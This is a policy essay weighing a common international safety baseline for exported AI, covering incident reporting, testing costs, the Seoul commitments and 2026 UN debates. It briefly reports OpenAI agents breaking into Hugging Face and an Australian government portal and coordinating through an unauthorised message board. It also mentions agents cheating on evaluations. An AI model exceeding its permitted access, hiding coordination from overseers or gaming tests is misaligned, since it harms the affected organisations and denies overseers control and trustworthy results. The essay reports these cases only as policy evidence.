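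The EU had a stronger claim. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI made one to the EU's AI Office. In October the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. However, the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

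Australia had authority over crimes against its own systems, and its inquiry is considering whether OpenAI could face charges. But Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. Prime Minister Albanese has since announced national AI laws for early 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*).

These cases support common rules, but they don't clearly support a common test for exports. OpenAI was running both agents internally, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and had not sold or released either one. A test before export would therefore have come too late. A good American rule on how developers contain and monitor their agents could have covered both cases without an international agreement.

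An agreement could add more on reporting, for example by having exporting countries require developers to notify a named office in any affected country within a few days. Australia would then have learned of its breach in August at the latest, assuming OpenAI complied as soon as it had documented the incident. American law gives little weight to foreign governments' interest in being notified. Arnold and Llerena also want the United States and its allies to share selected incident reports, and note that the EU AI Act already allows confidential exchanges with other countries.

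The case for a common test is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose among all the models available worldwide. If every American developer blocks such help but an equally capable French or Chinese open-weight model provides it, the American safeguards achieve little. Protection against misuse therefore depends heavily on the least careful exporter. National rules can prevent much of the harm from accidents, such as those caused by runaway agents, because each country that prevents its own developers' accidents reduces the total harm, whatever other countries do.

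### Repeated testing is costly

Companies that sell in many countries may have to prove the same thing many times. If the tests are similar, repeating them adds cost and delay but little safety. Harmonisation or mutual recognition could save most of that cost. Wasi and colleagues describe the present patchwork of rules as a non-tariff barrier, meaning an obstacle to trade other than a tax on imports. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* similarly predicts that coordination will reduce obstacles to innovation.

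Repeated testing burdens small companies far more than large ones. Suppose a test costs $200,000 in each of five countries. The total of $1 million is 50 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $2 million, and 0.05 percent for one that brings in $2 billion. If all five countries accepted one test, each company would save $800,000, which is a significant amount only for the small one.

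Figures on compliance costs are scarce. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. But this was a forecast for one market, and it covered applications such as software for screening job candidates rather than frontier models. It also doesn't measure how much of the work a company would have to repeat elsewhere.

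Belfield expects compliance for frontier models to cost a small fraction of what development costs, because only a few very rich companies can train such models and each does so only once or twice a year. This is plausible if only fees are counted, but less so if delays are included. A test that delays each model update by a month could cost a company more in lost sales than in fees.

Some duplication already exists. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports that California's law and the EU's code of practice both impose duties on leading developers, including on incident reporting, though a company may be able to use much of the same paperwork for both. The American export programme requires no safety test, so other countries do not yet have an American test to recognise in place of their own. Most of the savings from a common baseline would therefore come later, if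 more countries introduce tests.

Countries could also get these savings without agreeing on a minimum. Australia could accept British test results even if Britain set no pass mark and the United States took no part. One large buyer can also sometimes have the same effect as an agreement among many exporters. Wasi and colleagues give an example of a standard that spread without a treaty, the software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An American executive order and later purchasing rules made it a practical requirement for suppliers.

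In the exporters' game, cheaper testing helps somewhat. If shared tests cut the cost of testing, *c*, from 2 to 1, the threshold for *s*, the sales an exporter could win by skipping tests, rises from 1 to 2. An exporter that could win 1.5 by skipping would now test, but one that could win 4 would still skip.

### Buyers need a signal they can trust

An education ministry that buys an AI tutor may have nobody who can test the underlying model. It can read the developer's safety report, but that report comes from a company that wants to make the sale. According to UN India's *AI explained*, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that developers conduct many safety assessments themselves and called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards.

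When buyers can't tell safe AI from unsafe AI, careful sellers can lose too. Suppose a ministry would pay 100 for a safe AI tutor and 40 for an unsafe one, and half the tutors on offer are safe. If it can't tell them apart, it will pay at most 70 for either. A careful developer that needs 80 to cover its costs can't sell at that price and leaves the market. Only unsafe tutors remain, and the ministry would be right to offer 40. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. A credible certificate solves it, since the ministry can then pay 100 for a tutor it knows is safe.

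Australia's experience suggests that even a rich government can struggle to judge an AI system from outside. Twelve days after OpenAI's first email, Australian officials were still not confident that they knew what the agent had done. They became confident only after the company gave them a technical briefing. They were investigating rather than buying, but a buyer faces much the same difficulty.

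Surveys suggest that people value independent checks. In a 2023 study of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, three-quarters of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurances such as accuracy monitoring, independent review or certification. But respondents weren't buying anything, so their answers don't show that a ministry would pay more for a certified AI tutor or turn down a cheaper one without a certificate.

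A certificate common to all exporters could help buyers compare models from different countries. A developer can already ask a respected foreign institute to test its model, as Anthropic did with Britain's AI Security Institute before it launched Fable 5, and if buyers trusted the results, other developers would have a reason to do the same. But a buyer comparing an American model with a Chinese one needs results that mean the same thing for both, which separate national certificates may not provide. National certifiers can also have a conflict of interest. The US Commerce Department both promotes AI exports and houses the government's AI testing body, so a foreign ministry might reasonably give less weight to its certificate. A certificate that several competing exporters had agreed on, with testers from more than one country, would be harder to dismiss.

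A common baseline would also have to cover the right things. Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable label, modelled on food labels, that reports an AI system's bias, energy use and data sources. This could help a ministry compare AI tutors for fairness, but it would not show whether a tutor gives dangerous advice to a suicidal student.

A good certificate might remove much of the competitive pressure to skip tests. Today *s* may be positive partly because buyers can't see which systems are safe. Once they can, some will switch to exporters that test, and *s* may become negative. For faults that hurt the buyer, such as a prescribing assistant recommending the wrong dose, exporters might then need to agree only on what to test and how to publish the results.

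Exporters can't rely on buyers to demand protection against harms that fall on other people. A company that buys a model to write code loses nothing if the same model also helps a stranger make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay more for one that doesn't. For such dangers, exporters would still need to agree on a required result and on consequences for failing to meet it.

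## What are the arguments against a common baseline?

An argument against a common baseline is usually stronger against some forms of it than others. The most demanding form is a binding treaty, which would legally require governments to mandate certain tests and might create an international body to supervise them. Under a shared test method, countries would measure a danger the same way, but each would set its own pass mark and decide what happens after a failure. Under a narrow list of forbidden outcomes, exporting countries would promise to prevent a few extreme harms, such as an exported model helping a novice make a biological weapon, but each would choose how to do so.

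### Each country should make its own rules

The US government is the most prominent opponent of global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation). He said that Americans' elected representatives would make laws for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). He also said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause [AI's] further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

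Kratsios had given fuller reasons in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In his view, AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He argued that centralised control would hold back adoption, and that an obsession with risk, justified in the name of safety, would make AI more likely to become an instrument of tyranny. He would rather update existing rules for particular sectors and uses. For example, a medicines regulator might check an AI prescribing assistant, since it already understands prescribing. A democratic argument also supports his position: voters can correct a bad AI law by replacing the legislators who passed it, whereas correcting a bad treaty takes the consent of foreign governments, or withdrawal.

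President Trump may oppose strict AI regulation in general, not only global rules, but reports of his words differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as telling the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "any form of globalist regulation". The first wording would also rule out strict national laws. The second matches what Kratsios told the Security Council and fits better with an interview earlier that month, in which Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed open to working with Democrats on them, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

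The main problem with the sovereignty argument is that AI can cause harm across borders. Lawmakers who answer only to Americans have little reason to protect Australians, and Australia's parliament had no practical way to control how OpenAI contained the agent that broke into an Australian government portal. An export baseline also needn't transfer lawmaking power, because each government would impose the agreed conditions on its own companies under its own laws, much as the United States already does with chip exports. And if every country may legislate for its own people, countries that buy American AI may demand safety tests from the companies that sell it. The US government doesn't fully accept this. According to NIST, the tasks of the Commerce Department's AI testing body include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

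For now, American opposition rules out a binding treaty that includes the United States, since joining would require the support of the president and two-thirds of the Senate. Looser agreements remain possible. The United States signed the Delhi Declaration at the February summit along with China, the EU and many others, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In June, it promoted its own Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit, where Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A declaration is much less than a safety baseline, but the administration evidently objects more to international authority over AI than to international agreement. A shared test method, or a list of forbidden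 outcomes that each country enacted for itself, would not create such an authority.

### Buyers can turn to exporters outside the agreement

In the exporters' game, an agreement between the two exporters solved the problem. In practice, an exporter may refuse to join, and buyers who dislike the cost or delay of tested models can buy from it instead. Trump has this worry about China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." In the November interview, Reuters reports, he worried that regulation could drop the US to "a deep second position" and claimed that China had no comparable rules. Wasi and colleagues describe mandatory filings and security assessments in China for systems that influence public opinion or social order. Those rules don't cover exports, so Trump's claim was wrong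 about China's home market but is fairer when applied to sales abroad.

Lost sales can cost members money and also make the world less safe. Suppose that 100 foreign hospitals use AI systems, 90 from exporters that are about to sign an agreement and 10 from an exporter that will stay out. Before the agreement, each future member's system causes 0.4 units of harm a year and each of the outsider's causes 1. Total harm is 90 × 0.4 + 10 × 1 = 46 units a year.

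The agreement then cuts the harm from each member's system to 0.2. If no hospital switches supplier, the total falls to 28. If *m* hospitals switch to the outsider, the total is

0.2 × (90 − *m*) + (10 + *m*) = 28 + 0.8*m*,

which is more than 46 once *m* exceeds 22.5. The agreement would do more harm than good if over a quarter of the members' customers left. The less it improved the members' systems, the fewer departures it would take.

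How many buyers a common baseline would drive away depends on what it requires. A narrow list of forbidden outcomes should drive away few honest buyers, since a hospital, for example, loses nothing when its prescribing assistant refuses to help design a pathogen. A treaty that required slow approval of every update would drive away many more.

Customers could also avoid a baseline more easily through open-weight models than through access sold over the internet. A company that sells access needs enough chips to serve its new customers, and most advanced chips depend on a few countries that might be in the agreement. The developer of an open-weight model needs no extra chips, because users run the model on their own, so a single capable developer outside the agreement could supply every customer who wanted to leave.

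Members can make staying outside expensive. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those gases with countries that hadn't joined. AI exporters could similarly reserve chips or loans for countries that adopt the baseline, subject to world trade rules. The objection is strongest against a broad treaty that leaves out a major exporter. Members lose few sales from a shared test method alone, unless a product gets bad results, in which case the buyer has good reason to go elsewhere.

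### A test fixed today may soon measure the wrong thing

Even supporters of common standards accept that AI is difficult to standardize. Wasi and colleagues contrast it with information security, whose objectives are relatively stable. AI developers work in faster cycles, and nobody can specify all of a system's risks in advance.

A common baseline could become outdated quickly. For example, a rule might forbid models from giving a novice more help with a pathogen than textbooks and a search engine would, and testers might check this by comparing answers to a set of written questions. Within a year, developers may release agents that can order supplies, read photographs of a failed experiment and suggest the next step, and the questions would not cover any of these abilities. The rule would also become looser as search engines improve. They now show AI-written answers above ordinary results,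 so a novice using one gets more help than before, and a more dangerous model could pass.

Developers could also train their models on questions like those in the test, which might improve scores more than safety. Some models find their own shortcuts in tests, and NIST has published research on agents that cheat on evaluations.

A common safety test could become outdated, and an outdated test may be worse than none because buyers will still trust the certificate. Governments have already had trouble with a much simpler measure. The American diffusion rule judged what a model could do by the computing power used to train it, but developers were already making large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, which takes more computing power when the model is run, not when it is trained.

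Countries can guard against this by separating the duty from the test used to check it. The duty to prevent AI from giving real help with biological weapons could stay the same for decades, while a technical committee replaced the test as often as necessary. Wasi and colleagues propose modular standards with numbered versions for this reason. Each version could also expire after a year unless the committee renewed it, so an old test would not stay in force just because nobody had reviewed it.

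If the baseline were updated in versions, a buyer would have trouble comparing a model that passed the third version with one that passed the fifth, and whoever controlled the committee that wrote the versions would control the baseline. New versions also can't help with dangers that nobody knows how to measure, and government testers still face unresolved measurement problems.

The science of AI testing is immature, which is a strong argument against writing a test into a treaty, since treaties can take years to amend. The same argument applies to any shared test method that countries can't change quickly. A list of forbidden outcomes would stay useful for longer, though governments might struggle to tell whether a given model complied with it.

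### Large companies could shape the rules to suit themselves

Technical standards usually come from committees of experts, and large companies can afford to send more of them. Wasi and colleagues warn that standards have become trade barriers when incumbents captured them, when they depended on proprietary tools or when small firms couldn't afford to comply. Kratsios made a similar charge in India, saying that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries from the AI economy.

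Some incumbents' enthusiasm for rules adds to the suspicion. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both told the Security Council that voluntary restraint by companies was not enough. Amodei asked for common testing standards, Borenstein and Peltz report. Both men may well be right, and Altman added that a small group of Silicon Valley executives should not set the guardrails. But a rule that costs OpenAI little could keep a smaller rival out of the market.

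Regulatory capture can be hard to recognise. Suppose a baseline required every exporter to keep records of suspicious requests. OpenAI and Anthropic could comply easily, because their customers' requests pass through computers that they control. Mistral and Alibaba could not comply for their open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. The rule might be a sensible response to the risks of open-weight models, a way to get rid of cheap competitors, or quite possibly both.

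Governments can capture standards too. NIST describes "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" as a goal of its work, and its initiative on standards for AI agents combines industry leadership with American leadership in international standards bodies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council about major powers seeking "digital hegemony" through AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). But Chinese exporters would benefit if other countries adopted Chinese standards.

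A carefully chosen scope would limit the harm to small firms. If the baseline covered only frontier models, only companies that can already afford enormous training runs would pay for tests. A start-up that built an application on a tested model could rely on the developer's certificate, unless it altered the model in ways that affected the test results. Wasi and colleagues also recommend open standards, transparent decision-making and public infrastructure to keep costs down for small firms.

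This objection is weakest against the list of forbidden outcomes, because a company gains little by rewriting a sentence about biological weapons. Companies can much more easily shape a detailed test method to suit themselves, and a treaty would make such a method harder to correct.

### Importing countries have had little say

An agreement among exporters would leave out the governments of most people who use their products. Kratsios said in India that more than three-quarters of the billion users of America's leading AI platforms were outside the United States. Yet a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance.

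Countries that import AI could complain that a common baseline denies them technology, as some countries did about nuclear export rules. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries began to agree on conditions for nuclear exports, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India and other developing countries criticised the group as a cartel that denied them peaceful technology.

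Critics of a common baseline could also argue that exporters would test for the dangers exporters care about. A health ministry in Nairobi may worry less about biological weapons than about an assistant that gives good advice in English and dangerous advice in Swahili. It may also fear losing the product. If a safety test in Swahili costs $300,000 and the company expects to earn $200,000 from Swahili speakers, a rule requiring the test would lead the company to stop serving them.

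Importing countries don't necessarily want fewer rules. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told the Security Council that it couldn't wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, though he warned against both over-regulation and under-regulation. At that month's General Debate in the UN General Assembly, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Control, accountability and fair access were prominent themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

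Exporters could answer much of the complaint by giving importing countries votes on what the baseline covers and by paying for tests in languages with small markets. The baseline would bind only the exporters' companies, so importing countries could still set stricter rules. But they could not get products below the baseline from those companies, and a poor country that would rather have an untested health assistant than none would have a fair grievance. This is a reason to oppose a broad treaty or a method that requires many local tests. It is a weak reason to reject a list limited to catastrophic risks, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen also endangers people who never bought it.

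### Governments disagree about what counts as harm

"Safe" AI can mean different things in Beijing and Washington. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Governments also disagree about privacy. Records of users' requests help catch people who misuse a model, but a government could also use them to find dissidents.

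Negotiators might respond with wording so vague that everyone can sign it, such as a promise that exported AI will be safe and trustworthy, but such a text would change nothing. Or they might choose wording that helps censors. For example, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, provides for governments to share electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human Rights Watch and other groups warned that some governments punish peaceful criticism that severely. A government may refuse a request that it considers politically motivated, but it doesn't have to.

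An AI treaty against "harmful content" could similarly help a government demand that foreign models refuse to discuss a massacre or an opposition leader. Kratsios's warning about tyranny is most persuasive in this case.

Political disagreement matters much less where governments already share an aim. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and Amodei asked the Security Council for an agreement not to let AI build such weapons. Hürriyet Daily News also names infrastructure hacking as a risk that concerns both countries. Such hacking would be harder to ban, because both governments hack foreign networks themselves and want capable tools for it.

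Countries can still agree on a list of forbidden outcomes if it describes physical harms, such as the release of a pathogen, and avoids terms like "social order". They can also share a test method even when they disagree deeply. Wasi and colleagues accept that no definition of fairness is correct for everyone. They would have developers report at least one measure of fairness overall and one for subgroups, and let each country set its own legal limits. Developers could likewise tell buyers how often a model refuses political questions, without anyone deciding how often it should. A broad treaty on what AI may say would require countries to agree on such questions.

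### Different national rules reveal what works

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, and a common rule would stop countries from comparing different ones. If one country inspects models before release and another makes developers pay for harm afterwards, others can compare the results and copy the better rule. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis similarly described how a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Kratsios also argues for local governance, although he doesn't base his case on experiments.

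A common baseline could also spread a mistake to every country that adopts it. The Basel accords, common standards for bank capital that began in 1988, let banks hold much less capital against home mortgages than against most business loans. The legal scholar Roberta Romano has argued that these shared rules encouraged banks in many countries to follow similar strategies, which exposed them to the same losses in the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

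In a small example from AI law, three American states share one definition of a reportable incident, so any gap in that definition appears in all three states' laws. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the EU, whose law is written differently.

Countries can learn from such differences only if they measure results in the same way. If one counts every attempted misuse and another counts only injuries, comparing their totals won't show whose rules work better. A shared test method would make the experiments more useful, but AI exports would still distort the comparison. Brandeis had in mind experiments that would not endanger anyone outside the state. An open-weight model from a country with lax rules can cause harm anywhere, and that harm may be recorded in a country with strict ones.

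Disasters are also too rare to show which rules work better. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year under lax rules and a 0.5 percent chance under strict ones. If ten countries try each approach for 20 years, the expected number of disasters is two under lax rules and one under strict ones. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and getting better data would require more disasters.

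The value of letting countries experiment is a good reason to reject a treaty that dictates how they regulate, but it does not justify finding out by trial and error whether a model can help start a pandemic. Countries could agree that models must not help anyone do this and still experiment with ways of preventing it.

### A weak floor could hold back stricter countries

Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. An agreement that needs everyone's consent tends to settle near what the least willing participant will accept. If four exporters would accept required scores of up to 90, 80, 70 and 40 on a safety test, a floor that all four must agree to can be no higher than 40. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen in the United States have long made this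 argument against harmonisation in trade agreements.

A floor of 40 could make it harder for a country that prefers 90 to keep its own rule, even though it would be allowed to. Its companies would point out that the international standard is lower, and buyers might treat any certified model as safe enough. Under full mutual recognition, the country would also have to admit foreign models that scored only 40, and its own developers would then ask why they must meet a harder test.

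A baseline that starts weak can be strengthened later. The Montreal Protocol originally required its members to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 the richer members brought the date forward to 1996. The protocol also allowed any member to adopt stricter rules. However, industry quickly found substitutes for the gases, and safety research may not produce solutions for AI as easily.

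The three stricter countries could also start without the fourth. In the example, they could agree on 70 and invite it to join later, but until it did, they would lose sales to it.

The harm a low floor does depends on what it replaces. Government-backed exports now seem to have no floor, so even a floor of 40 would be an improvement. In the EU, it would lower standards if it displaced the stricter parts of the AI Act. The objection is a sound reason to reject a treaty that bars countries from exceeding the minimum, or one that combines a low pass mark with full mutual recognition.

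A shared test method avoids the problem if countries recognise each other's measurements but not each other's pass marks. A German regulator could accept a Seoul laboratory's finding that a model scored 60 and still refuse to admit the model. If the baseline is a list of forbidden outcomes, companies may treat whatever it omits as permitted. A list of catastrophes would not cover a prescribing assistant that sometimes recommends a fatal dose, so national law would still have to deal with it.

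## What have groups of countries agreed so far?

Groups of countries have signed several texts on AI safety since 2023, but none requires an AI system to achieve a particular result before a company can export it. Most are voluntary, and the only treaty is mainly about human rights. They still matter to a common baseline because exporters have accepted, in principle, some of the duties it would include. Companies' conduct after signing is also some of the best evidence of how far to trust voluntary promises.

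### Hiroshima and Bletchley Park

The Group of Seven (G7) began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Under the code's 11 points, developers should look for risks before and after release, use independent testers as well as their own, report publicly on what their systems can and can't do, and protect model weights from theft. The code is voluntary, and developers that adopt it still choose their own tests and decide how much risk is too much.

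In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting system for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The reports make it easier for outsiders to compare companies' claims, but the OECD doesn't verify them. For example, an education ministry choosing an AI tutor could learn from a report that the developer hires outside testers, but it might not learn which version they tested or what they found.

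Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, and they agreed to study the risks together while each developed its own policies. The declaration isn't binding, and its commitments are too vague for anyone to check. Its main practical result was a joint review of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that governments should help test powerful models before release. The government institutes that do this testing now belong to the Network.

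### What companies promised in Seoul

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI safety. China attended but did not sign. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that the signatories recognised their own role in identifying risk thresholds (the levels of danger they would consider unacceptable), but they did not set any.

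Companies made more specific promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 of them, including firms from the United States, China and the UAE, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the British and South Korean governments. Each company agreed to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development and use
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable
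- explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds
- publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025

If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised not to develop or release the model at all.

On paper, this comes close to a safety baseline, with a scope, a required result, some publication and a serious consequence for failure. But each company decides the important parts for itself. CeSIA, a French AI safety nonprofit, gives an example in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable projects. Anthropic had a threshold for models that make AI research progress twice as fast, while OpenAI's comparable threshold was five times as fast, so a model that tripled the pace would have crossed only Anthropic's.

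The commitments are also voluntary, so governments cannot fine a company for breaking them, and inspectors have no right to see the test results.

### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a framework is public. Soon after the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the original 16 companies' actions with their promises and found that the companies had fallen short. It worried that companies would improve their reputations by making safety promises without keeping them.

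The UK government's official text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained more signatories by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four companies joined, bringing the total to 20. More companies also published safety frameworks, and METR counts 12 that had done so by December 2025. That 60% rate is respectable for a commitment nobody could enforce, though all 20 companies had made it voluntarily.

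The eight signatories missing from METR's list matter for exports. They are all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), Mistral in France, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, IBM, Inflection AI and Samsung. The first five release open-weight models, which they can't recall once released. Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

Researchers scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent. The criteria were demanding, and those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is doing nothing. But buyers should not treat a published framework as proof of safety.

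Outsiders know least about whether companies obey their own frameworks. Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen. If the developer's own testers conclude that the help isn't quite "real", outsiders usually see only a summary of the evidence. A company can also change its framework. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its own to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly announce any such adjustment. Even with these conditions, the revision builds the competitive pressure from the exporters' game into a safety policy.

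### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, but not China. Signatories must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it, and it enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration opposes global AI governance, so ratification is unlikely for now.

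Countries that join must make sure AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have a way to identify and reduce risks, including testing systems before first use where appropriate. People whose rights an AI system violates must have access to a remedy. Each country reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. This is more checking than any of the voluntary texts provides, although each country reports on itself.

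The convention would do little to regulate exports. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each country may either apply the same obligations to other companies or take other appropriate measures. Governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and most research and development on unreleased systems is exempt. For example, a health ministry in a member country would have to consider its patients' rights before using a prescribing assistant, but the company that exports the assistant might face no new test. The convention also has no common measure of whether the assistant's underlying model helps with biological weapons.

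### From safety to adoption

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, just as the safety frameworks promised in Seoul were due. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the change of name as a shift from an exclusive focus on safety towards adoption. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participating organisations had to present company safety frameworks offsite, in hotels around the city. Governments had no formal occasion at the main summit to examine whether the Seoul signatories had met their commitments.

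About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and France, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. RUSI describes a leaked draft as vague and lacking firm commitments. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance argued that excessive regulation could hamper investment without making people safer, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Wildeford writes in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that other Bletchley signatories, including Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, didn't sign either, and blames the statement for dividing the international community.

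The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wanted the Paris summit to turn the earlier pledges into requirements. Companies would have had to run safety tests before releasing a system and share the results, Deccan Herald reports. The Centre for Future Generations had proposed, more modestly, that the governments in Paris take joint first steps towards standard risk thresholds, but the summit produced neither these steps nor the testing requirements.

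India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States returned as a signatory and China remained one, mainly because the Delhi Declaration commits its signatories to very little. The hosts organised the summit around seven themes, which they called chakras, and CeSIA titled its assessment *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). A group of AI companies also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi, including one to improve how they evaluate models in different languages. Such tests could help a health ministry in Nairobi that worries about bad advice in Swahili, but again no government agreed to require them.

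### The United Nations

The UN includes nearly every country, unlike the summits, which only selected countries were invited to attend. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence each year. It may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each is meant to end with a non-binding summary by its chairs.

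The panel had already published a brief on AI agents by the time the General Assembly met in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief details how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The panel cannot order companies to hand over records, so it depends on what they and investigators disclose.

Governments and companies had begun asking for firmer agreements. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, French President Emmanuel Macron urged rich democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails (Newsday, 2026). The US order against Anthropic's models, issued days earlier, overshadowed the discussion. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced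 AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign, although it was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same subject.

The meeting on 23 September was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that the international community must now regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Several of the speakers made specific proposals, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports:

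| Speaker | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, secure channels for sharing information about threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to assess models and verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, notification of serious incidents |
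| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | A common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for disclosing incidents, possibly with mandatory sharing of complete records of what an agent did |

Amodei's proposals combine a list of forbidden outcomes with a shared test method. He also wanted verification, which the Seoul commitments lack, so that a government would not have to trust Anthropic's own test results. Such rules could burden smaller rivals more, but they would also expose OpenAI and Anthropic to more scrutiny than they face now.

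The Council adopted no rule. It can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them, and the American delegation rejected any new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology and urged governments to promote open-source models, ABC News reports. The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance advancing on three levels that week, through the UN's young institutions, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and coalitions of like-minded states, one of which produced the next agreement.

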